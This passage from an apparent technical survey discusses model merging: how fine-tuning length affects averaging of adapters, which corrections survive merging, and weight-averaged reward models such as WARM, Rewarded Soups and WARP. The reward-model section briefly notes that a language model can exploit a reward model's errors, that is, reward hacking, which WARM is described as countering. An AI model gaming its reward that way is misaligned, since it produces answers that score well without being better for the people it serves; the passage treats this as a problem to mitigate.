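These paths run between a parent model and its descendant, whereas a soup usually averages siblings. Two code models trained from the same Qwen base might average well with each other even if neither averages well with the base. The branches of Ling-3.0-Tiny trained for hundreds of billions of tokens after the split and still averaged well, although they all used the same data.

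### How long to fine-tune, and which changes survive

Longer fine-tuning can also weaken the connection between models that start from the same checkpoint. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters for five tasks on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. For each adapter, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss, then saved versions at points from a quarter of that number of steps to five times that number.

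Plain averaging worked best with adapters stopped at 25% to 75% of the way to their lowest validation loss. Averages of adapters trained for five times the optimal length scored 14 to 23 points lower. The barrier between pairs of adapters rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues infer that the adapters never left their shared basin, and that noise specific to each adapter made the average worse. However, a barrier of 0.35 would be more than twice the barrier between the paired GPT-2 runs, and each barrier was measured between only two adapters, while the average combined five.

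TIES gave its best results with adapters trained past their lowest validation loss, so overtraining had not simply ruined the adapters. An earlier study of CLIP and T5 models had found that overtraining hurt TIES as well, so its effect on TIES may depend on the model or the adapter. The newer experiment also doesn't show when to stop training models for a soup of one task, where they are less likely to conflict.

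In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked which changes survive merging. They took questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered incorrectly and trained a separate adapter to correct each one, which worked for 639 questions. They then merged each adapter with random selections of the others and checked whether the model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

Corrections survived averaging more often when the original model had scored the right answer only slightly below the wrong one. The size of the weight change predicted survival poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.10. A simple explanation is that averaging shrinks every change. Suppose the right answer starts 0.1 behind and an adapter raises its score by 1. If averaging five adapters leaves a fifth of that increase, the right answer ends up 0.1 ahead. If it had started 0.5 behind, it would still be 0.3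 behind.

Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 81 adapters for different tasks on a Mistral model. Tasks on which the original model was already fairly accurate lost less from merging. Neither experiment measured a barrier, but both show that an averaged model can lose what the separate models learned even when its weights stay in the region where the model works. This is less of a problem for runs on the same task, because their weight changes can reinforce one another.

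### Reward models and human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

WARM, a method from 2024, averages the weights of several reward models to make errors in the reward harder to exploit. The models are fine-tuned for the same task from the same pretrained network, with different settings and data order, so their average is a model soup. In a summarisation experiment, a language model trained with the averaged reward model had a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model. The averaged model also memorised fewer incorrect preference labels than an ensemble did.

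Rewarded Soups (2023) instead averages the language models themselves. It trains copies of the same fine-tuned model on different rewards, then interpolates between their weights to get a compromise between preferences. The interpolated models came close to matching models trained directly on a mixture of the rewards. Models trained on different rewards can therefore stay linearly connected, at least after the fairly short training used at this stage.

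A later method, WARP, trains several language models with reinforcement learning, averages their weights, moves the average part of the way back towards the starting weights, and begins the next round from the result. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among the methods used to train the released models.
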